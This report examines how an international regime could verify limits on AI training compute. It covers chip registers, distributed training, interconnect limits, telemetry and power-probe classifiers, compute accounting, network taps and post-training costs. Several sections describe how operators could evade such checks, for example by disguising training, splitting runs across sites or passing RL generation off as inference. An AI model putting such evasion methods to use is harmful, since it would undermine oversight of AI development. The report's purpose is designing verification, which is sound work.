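The largest data centres give off a lot of heat and need substations and transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. Companies and journalists also report on many of them. Someone might disguise a data centre as another plant that uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting those plants too.

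Detection becomes much less certain at a few thousand chips. 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW. By a 2023 estimate, roughly 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW, so a site of this size would not stand out by its power use alone. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) likewise expect coarse energy measurements to reveal only large violations. Satellite images are similarly limited, because they may show that a building is a data centre without showing whether it contains AI chips.

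Better chips make sites harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which halves the power needed for a fixed amount of computing roughly every 18 months. Intelligence services that can find a site today could miss a later one that does the same work with less power.

### Spreading a run over many sites

The claim that chips must exchange data constantly has weakened the most. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares a compressed record of the changes. The sites combine these changes and start the next round from the same weights. Because they exchange much less data, and less often, an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

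Several groups have shown that this works. Early projects pre-trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) then reported on a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links, which was the largest run of its kind when the paper came out in March. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse than Llama on some tests of common sense.

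Each participant in that project was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The Agora project, which Avraham and colleagues described in July 2026, relied mostly on consumer graphics cards. Its 330 contributing machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days, while participants joined and left. The system was 63% as efficient as a central H100 cluster, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing capacity for the same output.

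Neither project came close to frontier scale. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, around a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Both projects were public and invited strangers to take part, so they show that distributed training is possible but not that anyone could do it secretly.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to estimate what a determined developer could do at a larger scale, and concluded that networks of small sites could exceed every existing or proposed training limit, even if each site was too small to require registration. At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training over slow connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place, and the penalty grows at larger scales. The exact figures are uncertain because the simulation extends results from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to networks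 with up to 250 times as many. Rahman still considers the general conclusion robust.

Scher and Thiergart anticipated the problem in 2024. They suggested that a state might split a run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, and thought a government that wanted to break a treaty would do this even if it cost 30% more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large runs could cease to be physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing.

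The possibility of distributed training is a strong objection to a regime that looks for big buildings, but a weaker one to a regime that looks for chips. Distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, along with more sites, purchases and technicians. Each of these gives investigators another chance to discover the operation. A developer can use fewer sites by training more slowly, but must then keep the operation secret for longer.

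MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposes a change to the institute's draft treaty. The original text required states to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The new version would also require them to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the high-bandwidth memory used by AI chips, which is the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because it limits the size of the model a site can train. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiply the number of sites needed by five.

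MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites. It thinks the operator would be very unlikely to keep them all secret once states had located most existing chips, protected whistleblowers and allowed inspections at short notice. Rahman's report, published a month later, is more guarded. He finds existing technical countermeasures insufficient and expects little from capping internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic. But he thinks that a chip register with limits on both computing capacity and memory, combined with whistleblowers, inspections and conventional intelligence work, would make it possible to monitor distributed training again.

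Whether the optimists or Mueller is right therefore depends on how complete the register is. If almost every AI chip is on it, anyone building a secret network has to obtain thousands of chips unnoticed, but if a large stock is missing, the state that holds it has already overcome the main obstacle to building one.

### Why track chips rather than data centres

Scher and Thiergart would build the regime around chips for this reason and two others. A rule about data centres covers far more than AI. When they wrote, over 80% of data centres' electricity went to non-AI work, and most sites had no AI chips. Some data centres run classified government networks. If inspectors would only be looking for AI chips once inside, it makes more sense to track the chips from the start.

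The other reason is that the supply chain is concentrated. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories needed to make AI chips, compared with tens of thousands of data centres worldwide.

Chips that have left the factory are harder to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for six clusters the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that a regime should worry about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if these are a small share of the world's total. A register that covered 99% of 20 million chips would still leave out 200,000.

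Large data centres are still a useful place to start, because relatively few of them hold most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both the data centres and the chips. They accept that monitoring data centres alone may be enough for domestic rules, where operators are less able to hide a site. For rules between rival states, they would rely mainly on monitoring the chips.

### Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger

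A regime could verify the size of every pre-training run and still miss dangerous models, because size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In 2024, Hooker questioned the link between training compute and risk and suggested that thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. They also expect the link to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

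Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind raises three more specific problems. One is that the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on how a developer uses it. OpenAI probably built its o1 model by giving its earlier GPT-4o extra reasoning training. This training likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Together with longer reasoning on each question, it raised the score on a set of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

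Developers also use compute in ways the usual count leaves out, such as distilling a large model into a smaller one or having one model write training data for another. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. A regulator who counted only the small model's training would greatly underestimate the compute used to produce it.

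The remaining problem is that a model can become more capable after training without any increase in its training compute. This can happen through inference scaling or by giving the model tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

These problems reduce what a regime learns by verifying pre-training, but they do not make pre-training harder to verify. Even with distillation, someone had to train the larger model, and a regime could have caught that run. Epoch AI still considers compute a useful measure because developers can estimate it in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most. This argument is stronger for a regime concerned with the next frontier model than for one concerned with a particular capability, which may later appear in a much smaller model.

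### Easier to verify, but still difficult

Scher and Thiergart say that even ruling out large training runs is difficult. Most of the methods in their 2024 report still needed years of research and development, except mainly for registers, physical inspections and security cameras. Re-running samples of an operator's work requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and they estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods, from satellite images to automatic reports by the chips themselves, and found none foolproof. They recommend combining methods so that one can catch what another misses.

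Verification must meet a high standard because the cheater may be a state. Scher and Thiergart would like it to make cheating many times more expensive, for instance by making a forbidden run take over 100 times as long. Researchers have so far estimated much smaller penalties. In Kimpson and colleagues' experiments, disguising the rhythm of training took about two to four times as much compute. In Rahman's simulation, distributing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about three times as much. A rich government could afford either. Scher and Thiergart think weaker measures can still be useful in combination, but the chance of exposure would then have to deter states more than the expense does.

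Greater access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors can tell whether a group of chips is training a model by reading the code running on them, which requires little new research. But the code may reveal the model's design, and the same machines may hold its weights. Governments could come to guard both as closely as military secrets, which gives them a strong reason to prefer checks that reveal neither.

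## How inspectors can tell training from inference

Data centres full of AI chips would still run legally under a ban on large training runs, because people could go on using existing models. An operator could train a forbidden model on the same machines that serve its customers, so inspectors need a way to tell whether the chips are training a model or running one.

Inspectors could tell training from inference by reading the operator's code, but this risks exposing the model's design and weights. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of training that inspectors can measure without seeing the code, such as the volume of data passing between chips or the electricity each chip draws. Other methods test whether the operator's own account of its work is true.

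### Data traffic between groups of chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy occupies a group of dozens or even hundreds. The chips within a group exchange data constantly, whether they are training the model or answering a customer's question, so heavy traffic inside a group is no evidence of training. Traffic between groups is more informative, because groups that train a model must share their gradients (the calculated changes to the weights), while groups that serve customers can work independently.

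Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters:

- Training: at 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients takes up about 1.3 × 10¹² bytes. A group sends and receives that much in every training step. If a step lasts 10 seconds, the traffic comes to just over 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, or very roughly 10¹¹.
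- Inference: a chip running this model handles up to about 10,000 tokens a second, and a token takes up about 2 bytes. A group of 72 chips therefore needs about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second, or roughly 10⁶.

These are rough figures, but they differ by a factor of about 100,000, so even a hundredfold error would leave a wide gap. An interconnect limit uses this gap by capping data flow between groups. With a cap of 10 megabytes (MB) a second, the 72 chips could serve customers as usual, but a single exchange of gradients would take about 37 hours.

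Low-communication training would reduce the delay. If the groups shared changes only every 500 steps, they would still wait 37 hours after each 1.4 hours of training. Compressing the changes would shorten the wait further, so progress in distributed training could eventually make a given cap too high.

### A small test of interconnect limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two linked machines, each with two A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Software on each machine recorded the traffic between them. Training averaged about 1 gigabyte (GB) a second over five minutes and inference about 10 kilobytes, which matches the factor of 100,000 in the estimate. Further training runs, with two models of different designs, reached 2–3 GB a second.

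Inference traffic varied with the type of output. Image generation came closest to looking suspicious, with peaks of about 700 kB a second, because a picture contains far more data than a few paragraphs of text. Short videos took so long to compute that they produced less traffic than images. The researchers proposed a limit of 1 MB a second for this setup. It would need adjusting for other sites, since they estimate that a busy group of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 would slightly exceed it.

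They then tried low-communication training, with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but it arrived in bursts of 150–200 MB a second, which the monitoring system easily detected. An alarm only reports a violation, while a hard cap on network traffic would also slow the training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a cap could make it a hundred times slower.

Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, even when the operator has done nothing wrong. Inspectors could allow brief exceptions or require the weights to pass through a server they trust. Loading is fairly easy to distinguish from training because the data flows in only one direction.

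The test was tiny compared with a real data centre, where one copy of a model may occupy dozens of chips and engineers divide the work among them in several ways at once. It also left out research experiments, which account for much of AI developers' computing and may produce different traffic. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so an average programmer could have falsified its reports. Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that enforces limits with separate network processors, which is a step towards preventing such falsification.

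Better equipment would not remove two other limitations of an interconnect limit. First, it has no effect on training within a single group. A group of 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, or in about four months with faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. A regime would therefore have to restrict the size of the groups as well as the traffic between them. Second, it is unclear whether the limit would stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

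### Recognising training from a chip's behaviour

Workload classification uses measurements of the chips to tell training from inference. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and the extra work affects a chip's temperature and its use of power and memory.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could recognise these effects. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and the rest were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

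Their classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised workloads running on chip models it had not been trained on. Inspectors could therefore develop one classifier and use it at many sites.

The classifier recognised 98.9% of the training but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. At a site where 10,000 chips were all serving customers, one round of checks would raise about 300 false alarms. Inspectors can adjust the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more training. Inspectors would need repeated readings, or a second method, before accusing anyone.

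The classifier also depends on honest readings. A cloud provider can trust them when it monitors a customer, because the customer does not control the underlying machine. A state that owns the machines could report invented figures. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would need chips with protected counters, readings signed with a secure key, and monitoring software that the operator cannot replace.

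Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200, the successor to the H100, so that they did not have to rely on the chip's own reports. An auditor would own the probe, and software on the chip could not forge its readings. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 0.955 out of 1 across the three categories.

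The clearest sign of training was a brief, recognisable drop in the chip's power draw when it updated the weights, because the chip spends that time mostly waiting for its memory. However, all the recordings came from a single H200. A regime would also need physical access to each chip it monitored this way, and probably a permanent presence on site.

Deliberate disguise makes training harder to detect. In the hardest cases, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43% of training, and Gargiulo and Kulp's caught 48–88% until they added a rule that raised the rate to at least 98%. Disguise also reduced training speed by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Large projects are harder to hide because they need many chips, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training that ran on several chips at once.

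### Checking work against a recording

These classifiers have to recognise forbidden work that may not resemble any of their examples. Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed that inspectors instead record what the permitted work looks like and investigate anything that differs. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from the power supply of one H200.

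The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson's system learned only from recordings of this work, then checked new recordings in five-second windows. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training. When run as a continuous monitor, it raised an alarm if it flagged three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

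One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if the same rate held for every chip at a 10,000-chip site, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Real customers would also use the chips in more varied ways than this experiment, which ran one small model with 168 million parameters.

The method depends on an accurate original recording. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly during that activity, so inspectors would notice the mistake. When the recording included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training later. Inspectors can test a monitor by running a known training job, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording. Inspectors would therefore need to know for certain what the chip was doing when they made the recording.

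### Compute accounting

Even a perfect classifier would tell inspectors only what type of work a chip was doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider that too coarse for rules that forbid particular kinds of training or use. They favour methods that make the operator explain what its chips have been doing. In compute accounting, the process has five steps:

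1. The operator declares its workloads, including the models, code and data it used.
2. Inspectors choose a random sample and re-run it on machines they trust. For training, they start from one saved version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved version. For inference, they give the declared model some of the same prompts and compare its answers.
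3. They calculate how many chip-hours the confirmed work should have taken.
4. They measure how many chip-hours the operator actually used, for instance with electricity meters on the servers.
5. They subtract one from the other. If too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run, the operator passes.

The sample in step 2 can be small. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, gives the formula. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, and re-running a false record always exposes it, then *n* random checks will find at least one with this probability:

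P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of the site's size. If the operator falsified a tenth of its records, 29 checks would give the same chance.

Step 3 is harder, because the number of chip-hours depends on how efficiently the operator used its chips:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

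Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s declares 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work over 30 days, and the law forbids any undeclared run above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the declared work would take about 278,000 of the 300,000 available chip-days. The remaining 22,000 would be enough for about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the site would pass. But if the operator had secretly achieved 45% utilisation, 53,000 chip-days would have been left over, enough for 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit.

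Inspectors could assume 45% efficiency to be safe. An honest operator that kept every chip busy at 40% efficiency would then have 33,000 chip-days it could not explain, enough in theory for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency that operators can achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it. They still expect a margin of error, so the method is better suited to detecting large violations than small ones.

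Re-running a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Cankaya argues that an exact match is possible if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests it processed together. The evidence so far is a proof of concept on a small model. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might produce false records that pass a re-run. They list further checks, such as making the operator start training from verifiably random weights, but do not know which combination would be enough.

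### What a power meter can and cannot rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might offer a simpler way to measure how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden work an operator could do without the total energy use revealing it. The paper assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran.

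The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an A100, the cost varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the precision of the numbers and partly on their values. A given amount of energy could therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues express the most hidden work that the meter cannot exclude as a fraction, β, of what the machine could do if it spent all its time on the declared type of work:

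β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ]

*h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The first term, *sh* + *b*, is the amount of hidden work that uncertainty about energy use could conceal. *s* reflects variation in the energy the declared work needs, and *b* reflects variation in the power the machine uses for everything else. The second term is the amount of hidden work that would fit into the machine's remaining time, where γ is the speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work. More declared work could conceal more hidden work but leaves less time for it, so β is highest at an intermediate value of *h*.

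In the worst case, β was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. Real operators might never reach this ceiling, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted further restrictions, the ceiling fell to 0.059.

If the same fraction applied to a large site with 10,000 H100s over 30 days, the meter could still miss up to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These results are compatible with the classifiers' high accuracy, because the classifiers look for patterns in a chip's behaviour and do not estimate total work. Inspectors would gain more from using a power meter alongside re-running than from using it alone.

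### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, so inspectors can check what the data contains. An interconnect limit requires them to know only how much data is moving.

In Cankaya's proposed system, taps sit on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. They convert the data passing through into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal it. The inspectors receive the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors select some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility. Computers there check that the data produces the same hashes, re-run the computation and test whether it complied with the rules. An operator that cannot supply the data fails the check.

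Taps are easier to use for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a self-contained unit, so the traffic at the unit's edge consists largely of requests, answers and files. Training across several units would send far more data between them. Inspectors would then have to place the taps around the whole training cluster or record only a random sample of its internal traffic.

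*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hashing all data that enters or leaves a data centre through monitored cables. This would not detect hidden training directly, but the operator could not send the resulting weights out through those cables without creating a record that it might later have to explain. Guards and sensors would have to prevent anyone from taking the data out another way, such as on a portable drive.

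Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, but a working regime would need much more than that. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around such technical methods until substantial further research is done, and they recommend combining them with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work.

### A facility that both sides can trust

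Re-running requires a place where computers can process the operator's weights and its customers' data. The operator must be sure that the inspectors cannot steal anything, and the inspectors must be sure that the operator has not rigged the results. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and run the computers, while the operator controls the surrounding building and checks everything that leaves it.

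Cankaya would put the facility inside the operator's own data centre and give it at least three separate sets of computers. The operator would trust one set, the inspectors another and a third party the third. All the sets would run the same check, and a result would leave the facility only if every set produced it. The operator would also receive a copy of every outgoing message through a simple optical splitter that both sides could inspect under a microscope. This design would not need a chip that both governments trust, which Cankaya considers nearly impossible to build.

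Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. They have developed systems that analyse radiation measurements in isolation and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed, since the measurements could reveal its design. An AI facility would have to do much more complicated work than these systems. It could also leak information through its failures, because a computer rigged to disagree with the others could reveal one bit of data each time it did so. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance how many such failures to tolerate.

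Cryptography might eventually replace the facility. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show, without revealing the weights, that a model produced a given answer. These proofs are slow to produce. In a test cited by Cankaya, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, which the chip could normally process in under a second. But inspectors need proofs for only a sample of answers, and one A100 could produce 3,000 such proofs in about four weeks. However, the proofs use whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the results may not match exactly.

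### What each method reveals about private data

The methods differ in how much they expose and in what they can establish.

| Method | What inspectors receive | What it could reveal | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limit | The amount and timing of traffic between groups | Little, though perhaps some clues about the model | Whether groups exchange enough data to train together |
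| Built-in chip readings | Power, temperature, memory use and similar figures | How busy the chips are and with what type of work | Whether a chip is probably training |
| External power probe | A detailed record of electric current | Possibly the model's design | Whether a chip is probably training, without relying on its software |
| Re-running | The result of each check | Weights, training data and prompts, if the facility leaks | Whether the declared work really took place |
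| Network taps | Hashes and the result of each check | The contents of the traffic, if a tap or the facility leaks | Whether traffic matches the declared work |

An interconnect limit works even if the operator encrypts all its traffic. The taps that Baker and colleagues describe need either unencrypted data or the decryption keys, so the taps require stronger protection.

The power probe could reveal confidential details of a model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of models and even their weights. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier performed almost as well after they reduced the number of measurements by a factor of 256. Inspectors could therefore agree to use a much less sensitive instrument, although it could still leak some information.

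A government that only wants to enforce a ban on large training runs could begin with the less intrusive methods and re-run work when it needs to explain an alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple traffic monitors with a few weeks of work. Enforcing a rule about which models people may run, or what they may use them for, would require someone to examine the work itself, so the government would need the sealed facility from the start.

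## When post-training needs monitoring

Post-training needs monitoring when someone already has a capable model and could make it dangerous with modest further training. Scher and Thiergart treat this as the middle case in their argument about availability. The training might add a skill the model lacks, such as exploiting software flaws, or remove the safeguards that stop people from using a skill it already has. A regime's options in either case depend on how much compute the training takes and where it happens.

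### Four kinds of post-training

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer shows the model examples of the output it should produce and adjusts the weights to make such output more likely. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training models to research questions on the web, fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters in about 15 hours on 16 chips. Those 240 chip-hours would cost roughly $600 at $2.49 an hour, the H100 rental price that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recorded in April. Anyone who can rent chips and assemble good examples can afford this.

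Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If one layer of a model is a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, about 67 million, LoRA might represent the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together these hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The amount of computation falls much less, because every token still has to pass through the whole model. LoRA mainly saves memory, because the chips don't have to store gradients for the original weights, so the training fits on fewer chips.

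Distillation trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model, fine-tuning six smaller open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Even if every example had been as long as the settings allowed, three passes through them would have taken about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for the largest model, or about half a percent of the compute in the 15-trillion-token pre-training run used as an example earlier. Getting the examples is harder, because it requires access to the stronger model. Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude (Denain and Wu, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026).

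Reinforcement learning varies most in scale. The runs in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) took between 8 and 18 H100-hours in total. DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model built on one of DeepSeek's distilled models, took 3,800 A100-hours. DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the resources used to build Olmo 3, an open-weight family from the Allen Institute for AI. The final post-training of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 97,000 H100-hours, not counting a fine-tuning stage shared with another version.

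The table sets these runs against a cluster of 16 chips, treating all the chips as equal.

| Post-training run | Chip-hours | Approximate rental cost | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, models of 1.7–4 billion parameters | 8–18 | $20–45 | 30–70 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, 9 billion parameters | 240 | $600 | 15 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, same 9-billion model | 1,536 | $3,800 | 4 days |
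| Reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR | 3,800 | $4,500 | 10 days |
| Final post-training, Olmo 3 32B reasoning model | 97,000 | $240,000 | 8 months |
| All post-training, DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 | Over a year |

The time in the last row is hypothetical, because DeepSeek-R1's weights alone, at 16-bit precision, would not fit in the memory of 16 H100s. A student could pay for the first few runs, but the last two need a company, a well-funded institute or a state, though a few hundred thousand dollars is very little compared with the cost of pre-training.

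These figures leave out the compute used to find a method that works. Morrison and colleagues report that experiments and failed runs took 82% of the computing time for Olmo 3, and over 91% in every post-training stage. Denain and Wu similarly found that final training runs accounted for only 10–23% of research computing budgets at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A group that has to invent its own method may therefore use ten times as much compute as its final run, which gives inspectors more to find, but a group that follows a published recipe can avoid most of that extra compute.

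### One step of reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning system has three parts, as explained by Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. The generator runs the model, the environment scores what it produces, and the trainer changes the weights. They work in a loop:

1. The generator makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each of a batch of tasks.
2. The environment gives each rollout a score. For a programming task, it might run the code and count how many tests it passes.
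3. The trainer compares each score with the average for the same task. It then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator, and the next step begins.

If two of eight attempts succeed and each success scores 1, the average is 0.25. Relative to the average, the successes then count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore works only on tasks the model can already solve some of the time, which is why the base model's capability matters so much.

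Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) gives a typical example for a model with 32 billion parameters. Each step uses 64 prompts with 8 attempts at each, and an attempt can run to 32,000 tokens. One H100 generates about 1,200 tokens a second across all the attempts it is processing.

- Tokens: 64 × 8 × 32,000 ≈ 16.4 million
- Time: 16.4 million ÷ 1,200 ≈ 13,700 seconds, or about 3.8 hours

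Eight chips would need about 28 minutes, though the real figure is usually lower because many attempts stop before the limit. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an average of about 14,600 tokens with a similar limit. But a developer repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

### Chip time and FLOP give different answers

Generating those 16.4 million tokens takes about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Updating the weights takes about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Some methods also compare the model with a fixed reference copy, for which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Generation is therefore only 20–25% of the arithmetic.

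Generation takes up a much larger share of the chip's time than of its operations. When generating 1,200 tokens a second, the H100 performs about 77 trillion operations a second, or 8% of its peak, because fetching data from memory slows it down. The update can process many tokens at once. At 40% utilisation, it would take the same chip about 2.2 hours, so generation would account for 63% of the total time.

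In practice, generation's share is often even higher. *APRIL* (2025) puts it at over 90% of running time and attributes part of the waste to a few very long attempts that hold up the rest of the batch. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, generation used 87% of the energy in the final stages of post-training.

Whether a regime measures FLOP or chip-hours affects which runs it detects. When converting FLOP to cost, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning run can therefore occupy a large cluster for weeks while adding relatively little to a FLOP total, so a rule based on chip-hours would catch it sooner. The wide range for reinforcement learning also weakens compute accounting, since an operator that achieved 20% could claim 5% and so account for four times as many chip-hours as the run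 used.

### Why post-training can look like inference

Morrison and colleagues describe the generator as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, 160 H100s generated attempts while 64 trained on them. The training chips spent about 75% of their time waiting, so only around 7% of the cluster's chip time went on updating weights. An inspector checking a random chip at a random moment would usually see inference or an idle chip. Power readings would also be misleading, because the generating chips drew about 600 watts each and the training chips only 130–220.

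An operator that took no precautions could still be caught. If 7% of chip time is training, 41 random checks have a 95% chance of finding some of it. In practice, inspectors would need many more checks to allow for false alarms.

Separating generation from training makes concealment easier. Hugging Face surveyed 16 open-source libraries for reinforcement learning and found that all had adopted a design in which generators and trainers run on separate groups of chips. Developers do this for efficiency, but an operator could also put the generators in another building and declare that they serve customers. The attempts are only text, and at 2 bytes per token, those in the example would take up 33 megabytes.

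The traffic to the generators is more revealing. They regularly need a full set of new weights, which takes up 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision for the 32-billion-parameter model. Machines that serve customers load a model and may then run it unchanged for weeks, so repeated deliveries of new weights would be a good reason to investigate.

A developer can make the deliveries less frequent. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, the generator produced 8,192 attempts at a time, and the trainer made 16 updates from them before it needed more. Chen and colleagues let their trainer use attempts up to 16 steps out of date, though attempts that are too old make training unstable. With LoRA, the developer only has to send the added weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore name LoRA and reinforcement learning as methods that might get around an interconnect limit.

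Inspectors would have an easier job if they could read the traffic, because they would see the same task attempted eight or sixteen times and could ask why none of the answers went to a customer. Reading the traffic requires the more intrusive methods, such as network taps.

### Post-training's growing share of compute

In early 2025, post-training was still a small part of total training compute. DeepSeek-R1, which started from the base version of V3, took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 (quoted in *DeepResearchEval*, 2026). For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, released late that year, the final post-training took about 9% as many chip-hours as the base model.

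Some companies had already gone much further. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that, according to xAI, its July 2025 model, Grok 4, used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, also claimed that it used ten times more than any rival model, according to R&D World. A chart shown at the launch suggested that compute for reinforcement learning had roughly caught up with compute for pre-training. These were promotional claims without absolute figures, so they are better evidence that reinforcement learning compute grew than of how much it grew.

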